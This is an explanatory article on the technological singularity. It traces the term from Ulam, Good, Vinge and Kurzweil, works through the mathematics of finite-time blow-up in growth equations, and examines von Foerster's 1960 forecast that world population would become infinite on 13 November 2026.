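# Mathematical models of the technological singularity and whether the term can be defined precisely

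## What "the singularity" has been used to mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technological change, usually driven by machines more intelligent than people, becomes so fast or so deep that human life afterwards bears little relation to human life before. The term comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving as it does elsewhere. The simplest example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. In some equations for the growth of population, output or knowledge, the quantity likewise grows without limit as a definite date approaches. However, hardly anyone who predicts the singularity expects anything to become infinite, and the writers who made the word popular meant several different things by it.

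### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The word first appears in connection with technological change in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 obituary of his friend, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster. The change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam does not record which of them used the phrase. He gives no equation or date, and does not hint at machines more intelligent than people. In complex analysis, a function near an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to every complex value, whereas 1/x simply grows in magnitude near zero. If the two men meant the term technically, it suggests the loss of any pattern more than growth without limit. But a page later Ulam describes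 von Neumann's political forecasting as "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical term for extending a function beyond the region where it is known, and both phrases read most naturally as metaphors.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under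 control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

The argument doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the one that designed it, or how long each redesign takes. If every redesign took as long as the last and gained less, machines would keep improving, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, connected the word "singularity" to the loop. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints a 2001 interview in which he remembers first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, and the column he published in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In the column, he wrote that the creation of intelligences greater than our own would be a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted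 space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly concerned with the difficulty this posed for novelists, and wrote that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Accounts of the subject often start instead with Vinge's later essay. Anders Sandberg credits that essay with coining the term in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. But Vinge lists the *Omni* column as his first attempt at the subject in print in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

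Vinge's (1993) essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* is still the fullest early statement of the idea. He predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected greater intelligence to drive faster progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence "on a still-shorter time scale". He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

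Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he thought still concerned normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was "the essence of the Singularity". Later in the essay, however, he imagines a future in which hardware improves but no machine ever wakes, and says that it lacks "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". A superhuman mind could exist without a runaway if it found its own successor too hard to design. The essay therefore uses one name for at least three ideas: superhuman intelligence, runaway growth in intelligence, and a limit on what people can foresee.

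### Constant and shrinking doubling times

Of the three, growth is the one that can be described mathematically, and doing so takes only a few terms. A growth rate is the fraction by which a quantity increases in a given time. For example, a town of 1,000 people that gains 70 in a year is growing at 7 per cent a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double, which at 7 per cent is about ten years. Growth is exponential when the rate, and therefore the doubling time, stays constant. In *The Socio-technological Singularity*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen explains a constant doubling time as the sign of a stable mechanism that produces a fixed number of new items for a given number of existing ones.

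Suppose two quantities start at 1 and take ten years to double for the first time. One keeps doubling every ten years, while each doubling of the other takes half as long as the one before, so its second takes five years and its third takes two and a half.

| Size reached | Years elapsed, every doubling taking 10 years | Years elapsed, each doubling taking half as long as the last |
| --- | --- | --- |
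| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 18.75 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 19.98 |
| 1,048,576 | 200 | 19.99998 |

The exponential quantity eventually passes any number, but it has a definite size on every date. The other quantity follows the curve 20/(20 − t), where t is the time in years. It passes a million about ten minutes before the end of the twentieth year, and it passes every larger number in the minutes that remain. Year 20 is a finite-time singularity, a date before which the quantity exceeds every finite level. The curve is a hyperbola, and it has no value at t = 20 because the denominator is zero there. Its reciprocal, (20 − t)/20, falls in a straight line to zero at year 20. Principia Cybernetica Web gives this straight-line fall as the mark of hyperbolic growth.

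A shrinking doubling time is not enough by itself to produce such a date. Suppose the first doubling takes 10 years, the second 5, the third 3⅓ and the fourth 2½, with each taking ten years divided by its number in the sequence. The quantity eventually outgrows every exponential, so its growth is called superexponential. But the doubling times add up without limit, so the quantity is still finite at every date. In the first century it doubles some 12,000 times and grows by a factor with more than 3,700 digits. Such a date exists only if the doubling times add up to a finite total, and calculus can show when they do.

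Exponential growth is easily confused with hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. Heylighen notes that the doubling time of scientific knowledge, which he puts at about 15 years, is falling, and he cautiously calls the process "super-exponential, and possibly hyperbolic". He adds that Vinge would expect the doubling time to reach zero and an infinite amount of knowledge to appear in a finite time. But Vinge's 1993 essay contains no quantitative model, as Sandberg observes, and Vinge describes the growth as "an exponential runaway", which taken literally never reaches infinity. Heylighen regards all such extrapolations as metaphors and sees little point in debating whether the date of the singularity is 2029 or 2035.

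### Kurzweil's exponential

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word familiar to the general public and tied it to exponential growth. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil 2005), defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its effects so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil knew the mathematical sense of the word, as the chapter's graph of 1/x shows, but he did not adopt it. He wrote that from a mathematical point of view there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates remain finite though extraordinarily large. He took the rate of progress to be doubling every decade, which would fit on the order of twenty thousand years of progress, at the pace of the year 2000, into the twenty-first century. That amount is very large but finite. Growth also remains finite in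 what he calls double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially and the doublings shorten roughly as in the 10, 5, 3⅓ sequence above.

Kurzweil replaced infinity with a "nearly vertical" stretch of the exponential curve, which begins soon after a bend he calls its knee. An exponential has no such bend. Every doubling takes the same time, and the point where the curve seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the graph. In Kurzweil's own parable, lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1 per cent of a lake, and seven doublings later they have covered it and killed the fish. The size of the lake determines when this happens. On a lake 128 times as large, the pads would still cover less than 1 per cent at that point. So if the history of technology has a knee, something outside the curve must determine where it is, such as how fast people can absorb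 change. Kurzweil partly concedes this when he says that the change will look like a break from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity".

Nearly two decades later, Kurzweil wrote more bluntly in *The Singularity is Nearer* that he uses the term "as a metaphor" for our inability to comprehend such a radical shift with our present intelligence, and that he does not suggest rates of change will become infinite. By then he was treating the singularity as an event, the merging of human brains with AI, which he still expected around 2045.

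### Sandberg's nine meanings

By the time Sandberg surveyed the literature, the word had in his view acquired "an unfortunately large number of meanings". He counted nine:

- *Accelerating change*: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. Sandberg files Kurzweil here.
- *Self-improving technology*: better technology speeds up the development of still better technology.
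- *Intelligence explosion*: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop, as Good argued.
- *Emergence of superintelligence*: technology creates minds smarter than human ones, at whatever speed.
- *Prediction horizon*: rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to foresee from what we now know. This is where he puts Vinge.
- *Phase transition*: the world shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance one in which posthuman or artificial intelligences succeed humanity.
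- *Complexity disaster*: growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes, after which different dynamics must take over.
- *Inflexion point*: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment at which it stops speeding up and begins to slow down.
- *Infinite progress*: the rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in finite time.

Only infinite progress is a singularity in the literal mathematical sense, and Sandberg notes that few people, if any, find it plausible. The one possible exception he could think of was the physicist Frank Tipler. In Tipler's Omega Point theory, an infinite amount of information arrives as the universe collapses, but even then no observer reaches the end in subjective time.

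The other meanings are distinct, though they overlap and writers mix them freely. An inflexion point, where a smooth curve is about to flatten, is nearly the opposite of infinite progress. Superintelligence does not require acceleration. Sandberg sketches a case in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises linearly. Machines passing the human level would be momentous, even though no growth rate had increased. He thought the main clusters of meanings were accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. Even within a cluster, writers disagree about whether the change is local or global, and whether it happens over computer timescales or historical ones.

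Other definitions are even broader. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) report in *Singularity Hypotheses* that the term refers to "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization" before the middle of this century, a definition that does not involve a growth curve.

Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, complains that readers assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, observe that nothing physical becomes infinite, and dismiss the whole subject. They make this assumption because several of the growth models in his survey reach infinity at a finite date. Hardly anybody believes in infinite progress, however, and the people who build these models mostly treat the infinity as a sign that the model will stop applying sometime before that date. Sandberg compares the models to Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, whose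 equations also contain singularities. Those singularities mark the limits of the theories and have not led physicists to abandon them. He draws a more modest conclusion from the growth models, that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth, and calls this the most solid finding.

A model can therefore have a singularity even if its author does not believe in it, and people can believe in the singularity without having such a model. This leaves two separate questions: under what conditions a growth model diverges at a finite date, and whether that divergence corresponds to anything people mean by "the singularity."

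## When a growth equation reaches infinity in finite time

Whether a growth model diverges at a finite date depends on how strongly the quantity feeds its own growth. Write A for the quantity, which may be a population, an economy's output or the capability of AI systems, and dA/dt for its speed of growth, the amount it gains per unit of time. The usual starting point is a power law:

dA/dt = kA^p

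k is a positive constant and p is the growth exponent. When A doubles, its speed of growth is multiplied by 2^p. If p is 1, the speed doubles, so the growth rate, which is the speed divided by A, stays the same. If p is 2, the speed quadruples and the growth rate doubles.

### Solving the power law

To find the size of A at each date, first collect everything that involves A on one side:

A^(−p) dA = k dt

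Then add up both sides, from the starting size A0 at time 0 to the size A at time t. For any p other than 1, this gives

(A0^(1−p) − A^(1−p)) / (p − 1) = kt

Suppose p is above 1. Then 1 − p is negative, so A^(1−p) shrinks towards zero as A grows, and the left side can never exceed A0^(1−p)/(p − 1), however large A becomes. But the right side rises steadily with time, and it reaches that ceiling at

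t* = A0^(1−p) / ((p − 1)k)

Rearranging for A gives A(t) = [(p − 1)k(t* − t)]^(−1/(p−1)), a constant multiple of a positive power of 1/(t* − t). A therefore grows without bound as t approaches t*, a pattern called hyperbolic growth.

Let A0 be 1 and k be 0.02 a year, so that growth starts at 2 per cent a year whatever the exponent. With p = 2, t* is 1/0.02, or 50 years, and the curve is 50/(50 − t), which reaches 2 after 25 years, 4 after 37.5 years and 8 after 43.75 years. With p = 1.1, t* is 1/(0.1 × 0.02), or 500 years. With p = 1, the formula for t* divides by zero and no longer applies. Integrating 1/A gives a logarithm instead, and the solution is the exponential A0·e^(kt), which never reaches infinity in finite time. When p is below 1, A^(1−p) grows without limit along with A, so A has no upper limit but also never reaches infinity in finite time.

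| p | First doubling | Each later doubling, compared with the one before | t* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 41.4 years | 1.41 times as long | none |
| 1 | 34.7 years | equally long | none |
| 1.1 | 33.5 years | 0.93 times as long | 500 years |
| 2 | 25 years | half as long | 50 years |
| 3 | 18.75 years | a quarter as long | 25 years |

The factor in the third column is 2^(1−p). The doubling times form a geometric series, so their total is finite only when this factor is below 1, which requires p to be above 1.

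In the formula for t*, kA0^(p−1) is the initial growth rate, so the time left at any point is 1/((p − 1)g), where g is the current growth rate. With p = 2, an economy growing at 2 per cent a year has 50 years left, and when its growth rate reaches 4 per cent it has 25. The date depends on the starting size as well as on the equation. With p = 2, a quantity that starts twice as large reaches infinity in half the time. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, call a singularity of this kind "movable". By contrast, dA/dt = A/(50 − t) diverges at year 50 from any positive starting size, because the equation itself contains the date.

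A cruder calculation by Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, starts with a population of two growing at 2 per cent a year. It doubles the growth rate each time the population doubles and holds the rate constant in between. The doublings take 34.65, 17.33, 8.66 years and so on, so the population reaches infinity after 69.3 years. The smooth equation with p = 2 and the same start takes only 50 years, because its growth rate is already rising during the first doubling. Sornette and Cauwels also warn that hyperbolic growth can be deceptive, since for most of its course it is gentler than an exponential that it later overtakes. An exponential growing at a steady 4 per cent from the same initial population stays ahead of the p = 2 curve until almost year 40.

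### The blow-up condition

The same reasoning works for any rule that makes the speed of growth depend on size alone. Write the rule as dA/dt = f(A). At size A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a town that gains 5 people a year needs a fifth of a year to gain one. Adding up the times for all the gains from A0 to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to infinity

If this total is finite, A passes every finite level by that date. If it is infinite, A may still grow without limit, but only over infinite time. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), calls a finite integral the blow-up condition and adds that f must be positive at every size from A0 upwards. This second requirement is needed because growth can stall. If f(A) is 0.02A²(1 − A/1,000), early growth looks like the p = 2 curve, but f falls to zero at 1,000 and A never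 exceeds that level.

Mathematicians call this criterion Osgood's test. *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa, 2010) traces it to an 1898 paper, and *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) gives an exact modern statement. When f is positive, has no jumps and is never infinitely steep, the solution reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the integral is finite, and the value of the integral is the time it takes.

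Ceballos-Lira and colleagues apply the test to cracks in materials under repeated stress, whose speed of growth is a power of their length. For a crack without random disturbances, their formula for the date of divergence is the same as the one for t* above, with p written as 1 + α. Real cracks never become infinitely long, since a crack in an aircraft wing, for example, reaches the far side of the wing first. They therefore also estimate how likely a crack is to have reached a given length by a given date.

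They extend the test to growth whose surroundings change as well. Suppose that dA/dt = a(t)f(A), where the multiplier a(t) varies with time. Then A diverges at a finite date only if the multiplier, added up over all future time, comes to more than the integral of 1/f(A). With f(A) = A² and A0 = 1, that integral is 1. Let the multiplier start at 0.02 and fade exponentially:

- If it fades at 1.5 per cent a year, it adds up to 1.33, and A diverges after 92 years instead of 50.
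- If it fades at 3 per cent a year, it adds up to only 0.67, and A levels off at 3.
- If it fades at exactly 2 per cent a year, it adds up to 1, and A grows exponentially at 2 per cent for ever.

So steady exponential growth does not prove that the underlying feedback is weak. Feedback with p = 2 could also produce it if conditions deteriorate at exactly the rate needed to offset the extra acceleration.

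The blow-up condition covers every size up to infinity, so data over a limited range cannot settle whether it holds. An equation could agree with dA/dt = 0.02A² until A reaches a million and keep the growth rate constant from then on. A would follow the hyperbola until 26 minutes before the end of year 50, then double about every 18 minutes without ever diverging. Conversely, a quantity could grow at a steady 2 per cent for 691 years, until it reaches a million, then switch to p = 2 and diverge 50 years later. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm a coming singularity nor rule one out.

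### Superexponential growth without a singularity

A quantity that obeys dA/dt = f(A) grows superexponentially when f stays positive and the growth rate f(A)/A increases without bound as A increases. For a power law, where f(A) is proportional to A^p, this happens only when p is above 1, which is also the condition for a singularity. Superexponential growth and a singularity are therefore equivalent for power laws, but Ord shows that they are not equivalent in general.

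His main example is dA/dt = A·log(A), where log is the natural logarithm. The growth rate is log(A), which has no upper bound, so the growth is superexponential. To solve the equation, divide both sides by A. The left side is then the growth rate of A, which is also the speed at which log(A) rises, and so

d(log A)/dt = log A

The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A is the exponential of an exponential: A(t) = A0^(e^t). A0 must be above 1, because the logarithm of a smaller number is negative and A would shrink. A grows extremely fast, but it is finite at every date.

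Squaring the logarithm gives dA/dt = A·(log A)². Dividing by A gives d(log A)/dt = (log A)², which is the p = 2 equation with log A in place of A. The logarithm therefore reaches infinity at a finite date, and so does A. If both equations are multiplied by 0.02 and started at A = e, about 2.72, both begin with growth of 2 per cent a year. With the logarithm squared, A reaches infinity after 50 years. Without the square, A is about 15 at that point, about 1,600 after a century, and a 24-digit number after two centuries.

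Applying the same substitution again shows that dA/dt = A·log(A)·log(log A) gives triple-exponential growth, which is finite at every date. Each further nested logarithm included as a factor adds another level of exponentiation, and A still remains finite. But raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes A reach infinity in finite time.

After deriving the A·log(A) equation, Ord discovered that Kurzweil had proposed it in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil preferred it to equations that raise A to a power above 1 because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. The equation also produces his double exponential, and it is a smooth version of the doublings that take 10, 5 and 3⅓ years.

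Economists make a similar distinction. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek use the term "Type I growth explosion" for a growth rate that rises without bound over time, and "Type II" for output that becomes infinite in finite time. They take both terms from Philippe Aghion and his colleagues.

The appendix to Ord's paper lists many growth laws with their solutions. The selection below shows the general shape of each curve, without constants.

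| Speed of growth, f(A) | Shape of A(t) | Kind of growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| √A | t² | slower than exponential |
| A | e^t | exponential |
| A·log(A) | e^(e^t) | superexponential, no singularity |
| A·(log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | singular, not hyperbolic |
| A^1.001 | 1/(t* − t)^1000 | hyperbolic |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | hyperbolic |
| A³ | 1/√(t* − t) | hyperbolic |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | singular, not hyperbolic |

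Going down the table, the speed of growth depends more steeply on size, but across the last five rows the curves become flatter near the singularity. With f(A) multiplied by 0.02, the A·(log A)² curve that starts at e, the A² curve that starts at 1 and the e^A curve that starts at 0 all diverge at year 50. Five years earlier, the first has passed 22,000, the second is at 10 and the third is at only 2.3. The third reaches 10 just 20 hours before it diverges, and 20 about three seconds before. Under a steeper law, more of the growth happens immediately before the singularity. Because some curves that diverge at a finite date rise faster than any hyperbola and others more slowly, Ord uses "singular growth" for all of them.

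### Why economists call p = 1 a knife edge

Within the power-law family, growth can stay exponential only if p is exactly 1. If p is slightly lower, the growth rate falls towards zero as A increases, and if p is slightly higher, A reaches infinity in finite time. Economists call a result that depends on one exact value a knife edge, and many regard it as a defect in a theory. The growth theories of the 1980s and 1990s began by assuming exactly constant returns to capital, so that adding a given percentage to capital always added the same percentage to output. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, called this "a very nonrobust assumption" and a poor basis for a theory of growth. Growiec (2010) points out that several well-known models impose the same restriction on different quantities, one on physical capital, another on human capital and a third on productivity.

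Models with p just above 1 and just below 1 make almost the same predictions for the next few centuries, even though only those above 1 reach infinity in finite time. If a quantity again starts at 1 and initially grows by 2 per cent a year, after 500 years it reaches about 21,000 with p = 0.999, 22,000 with p = 1 and 23,200 with p = 1.001. The last reaches infinity, but not until year 50,000. As p falls towards 1, the date of the singularity moves later without limit.

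The knife-edge argument also assumes a power law. If p could be any number in some range and no value is favoured, the chance that it is exactly 1 is zero, so growth must be either slower than exponential or singular. Ord objects that this conclusion depends mostly on the assumed form of the equation. Someone who gives even a modest probability to A·log(A) must give at least that much to growth that is superexponential but never diverges. He suggests that such a law might arise if A is the number of AI researchers working on AI and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another. Total progress is then proportional to A·log(A). He still considers the zone between exponential and singular growth narrow for smooth equations, since diminishing returns could easily push a process out of it, but much wider when growth comes in discrete steps.

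Estimating p from data does not remove the difficulty, because the exponent may change with A. The local exponent is the percentage by which the speed of growth rises when A rises by 1 per cent. For A·log(A) it is 1 + 1/log(A), which is about 1.07 when A is a million. For A·(log A)² it is 1 + 2/log(A), or about 1.14 at the same size. Both exponents stay above 1 at every size and fall towards 1 as A grows, but only the second law leads to a singularity. An estimate above 1 is therefore some evidence for a singularity, as Ord accepts, but it also matters how the exponent changes as A grows.

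### Two quantities that feed each other

A quantity does not need a growth exponent above 1 of its own in order to diverge. Suppose that x and y each grow in proportion to the other's level times their own:

dx/dt = kxy and dy/dt = kxy

If y were constant, x would grow exponentially at the rate ky, and likewise y would grow exponentially if x were constant. But both grow, so each raises the other's growth rate. If they start equal, they remain equal, so y can be replaced by x in the first equation, which becomes dx/dt = kx². The two feedbacks together therefore produce hyperbolic growth with p = 2. With k = 0.02 and x and y starting at 1, both reach infinity at year 50.

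The variables x and y become infinite at the same time even if they start at different values. They always grow by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. If x starts at 1 and y at 0.1, x stays exactly 0.9 ahead. Substituting y = x − 0.9 into the first equation and applying the blow-up condition gives a singularity after about 128 years, so the lower starting value of y delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it.

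Johansen and Sornette analyze a more general case with a constant population, in which technology A and capital K drive each other's growth. Technology grows at a rate proportional to A^θ·K^β, and capital at a rate proportional to A^(1−α)·K^α, with α between 0 and 1. If capital is held constant, technology diverges only if θ is above 1. If both can grow, they diverge at the same time if θ + β is above 1, even if θ and β are each well below 1 (for example, 0.5 and 0.6). Technology then rises faster than capital.

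Feedback can run entirely through the second quantity. Ichida studies growth whose speed depends on the system's memory raised to a power p, with no direct effect from its present size. The memory is a weighted total of past sizes that gives older ones progressively less weight. If the memory is weakened to nothing, growth stops, but with any lasting memory and p above 1, the quantity reaches infinity in finite time. This is possible because the memory includes the most recent past, so the feedback has no minimum delay.

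### When only the speed becomes infinite

In some equations the speed of growth becomes infinite while the quantity remains finite, which mathematicians call quenching. Ichida gives du/dt = 1/(1 − u) as the standard example. Starting from zero, the solution is u = 1 − √(1 − 2t). It reaches 1 at t = ½, where its slope is vertical and the equation no longer applies. Johansen and Sornette mention a less obvious case, the curve defined by p(t) = e^(t·p(t)), where p is the population, not an exponent. The population starts at 1 and rises to e, about 2.72, at t = 1/e, where its growth rate becomes infinite.

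Neither curve has a finite-time singularity, but both fit the wording of Sandberg's "infinite progress", which requires only the rate to become infinite. For a quantity to become infinite by a finite date, its rate of growth must exceed every finite limit, but the rate can also become infinite for an instant while the quantity hardly changes.

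## The population forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, fitted an equation to 24 estimates of world population, the earliest for the time of Christ. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in November 1960, they used it to predict that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed with about 8.3 billion people alive, making this one of the few published singularity dates that can be compared with the outcome.

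### The argument and the formula

The authors began with dN/dt = aN, where N is the population and a, which they called productivity, is births minus deaths per person per year. Biologists usually let a fall as N rises, because crowded creatures compete for food and attract predators. Growth then follows an S-shaped curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. The authors accepted this for creatures that cannot communicate. People can, so they form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole species acts as one player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be a more effective coalition, with fewer hazards and better living conditions. So the authors tentatively let a rise with N:

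a = a0·N^(1/k)

Substituting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = a0·N^(1+1/k), a power law with growth exponent p = 1 + 1/k. For any positive k, p is above 1. The hypothesis therefore already contained a singularity, and the data served mainly to date it. A least-squares fit gave k = 0.990 ± 0.009, which makes p about 2.01, and a singularity at 2026.87 ± 5.50 years. With the third fitted constant, (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11, the solution is the formula that later writers usually quote:

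N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) wrongly describes the errors as unstated, since all three margins are in the original paper.

The decimals in 2026.87 correspond to the middle of November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of day was a joke, and that a margin of five and a half years either way did not support naming a specific day. That margin, which runs from 2021 to 2032, also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Four decades later, Johansen and Sornette fitted a more elaborate singular curve and got 2052 ± 10, which does not overlap with the earlier range.

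Von Foerster and colleagues were more confident than this. They calculated that Charlemagne, using their formula and the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought their own forecast was more reliable still, because it extrapolated only 4 per cent beyond their last observation, measured in years since the time of Christ. Over those remaining years, however, their formula has the population double infinitely many times.

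Modern estimates also cast doubt on the claim about Elizabeth. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that two millennia of population growth do not fit a single hyperbola. Population before about 1700 fits a much slower curve, with a singularity in 3130. Growth roughly quadrupled in speed around 1693, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and only the later curve gives a date near 2026 (he gets 2030). On his figures, an Elizabethan forecaster would have been wrong by about 1,100 years.

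The authors also extrapolated backwards for fun. The formula gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago and a single "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They remarked that the assumption of communication loses some of its meaning that far back.

### A forecast or a warning

*Science* printed two batches of letters about the paper in 1961, according to Umpleby in *Papers on World Population*. HeadTopics' *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026) reports that some of the mathematicians and demographers who wrote in called the work ridiculous and absurd. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) summarises a more substantial objection, that the model neglected practical limits on how quickly people can multiply. With p close to 2, each doubling takes about half the remaining time, so from the summer of 2025 the population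 would have had to double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The equation therefore had to fail before 13 November 2026, even with unlimited food and space.

Von Foerster and his co-authors defended their mathematics in reply. The two sides also disagreed about what a population model should contain. Demographers worked from fertility and mortality and assumed that trends would settle down. Von Foerster's side added people's ability to communicate and so enlarge their resources, and saw no sign in the record that trends were settling. Their further reply, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", appeared in *Science* in 1962. In demography, a projection is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen.

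By that standard the headline claim was a projection. In the paper's subtitle, the population approaches infinity only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". The authors then proposed making that condition false with a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would hold the population at a constant level. They calculated that this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to families of just over two children. They would have had no reason to recommend this if they thought the infinity inevitable, or even possible. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) likewise treats "doomsday" as von Foerster's wry name for a trend that would have to change before that date.

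The warning in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" included a real forecast. The paper concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding people for at least three more generations, so scarcity would not slow growth, and the great-great-grandchildren of people then living would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. It predicted that growth would keep accelerating without deliberate control. The formula produces such crowding only near the end, giving about 60 trillion people a day before the singularity, or one for every two square metres of land.

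The historian Alan MacEachern reads the paper as serious science presented in an absurd, attention-grabbing way, and connects the style with von Foerster's other career as a stage magician, according to The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026). Some readers took the curve literally. According to HeadTopics, a chemical-industry witness cited the population explosion to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 as a reason to keep using pesticides, and the equation served as evidence in a 1971 abortion case before the United States Supreme Court that the state had no compelling interest in more births.

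### When the curves parted

The table compares the formula's values for the start of each year with mid-year figures from the United Nations' 2024 revision of *World Population Prospects*. The UN's figure for 2026 is a projection.

| Year | Formula (billions) | United Nations (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
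| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years, the formula's predictions were too low. Umpleby, a cyberneticist who followed the debate for decades, published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", a note in *Science*, in 1987. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. According to IBTimes UK's *'End of the World' Is 12 Days Away, According to 1960 Study* (2026), MacEachern says the population began to fall short of the formula around 1993. The two accounts hardly conflict, since the UN's figures cross the formula's curve at about that time and a small revision to the estimates can move the crossing by a year.

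Other writers date the break differently because they look at the growth rate. The formula gives a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the years remaining, or about 1.5 per cent in 1960, 1.9 per cent in 1975 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. The actual rate was around 2 per cent in the 1960s, met the formula's rising rate in the mid-1970s and then kept falling. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* similarly dates the divergence to the late 1970s. By then the population was about an eighth above the curve, and the curve took almost two decades to catch up.

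UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) reports MacEachern's observation that the formula did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. It did so partly because population grew faster than the formula predicted at first and then more slowly, so the two errors offset each other. In 1990 the total population still seemed to fit the theory, although the growth rate had been falling for over twenty years when the formula required it to rise.

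The cause was the demographic transition, in which a society moves from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, as medicine, sanitation and food supplies improve. Birth rates fall later, and in between the population grows unusually fast. Much of the world was at that stage in 1960. The UN estimates that women worldwide then had nearly five children each on average and now have about 2.2.

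Von Foerster and colleagues did not allow for this, because they took the growth rate to reflect the living standard. They expected better cooperation to improve living conditions, and better conditions to produce more people. Cooperation did improve conditions, but people who could afford to raise more children chose to have fewer. The birth rate fell by half, as the authors had recommended, but no peoplo-stat caused the drop. Some governments, above all China's, pushed hard for smaller families, yet fertility also fell in many countries where the state applied little pressure.

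*Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018) gives an estimate from the early 1970s of 3.7 billion people, increasing by 74 million a year. The UN's figures for 2026 imply an increase of about 70 million a year among 8.3 billion. The population more than doubled while its annual increase hardly changed, so the local growth exponent averaged about zero over the period, rather than the 2 that the formula required.

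Cuthbertson (2026) reports in *A 1960 study predicted the world will end today. Here's why* that the UN now expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in 2084. This is also a projection, and *Population Growth, Energy Use* raises the possibility that "renegade" groups with slightly higher growth rates could make up most of the population within a few generations, which would undermine any model based on today's averages.

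### Keeping the past and removing the infinity

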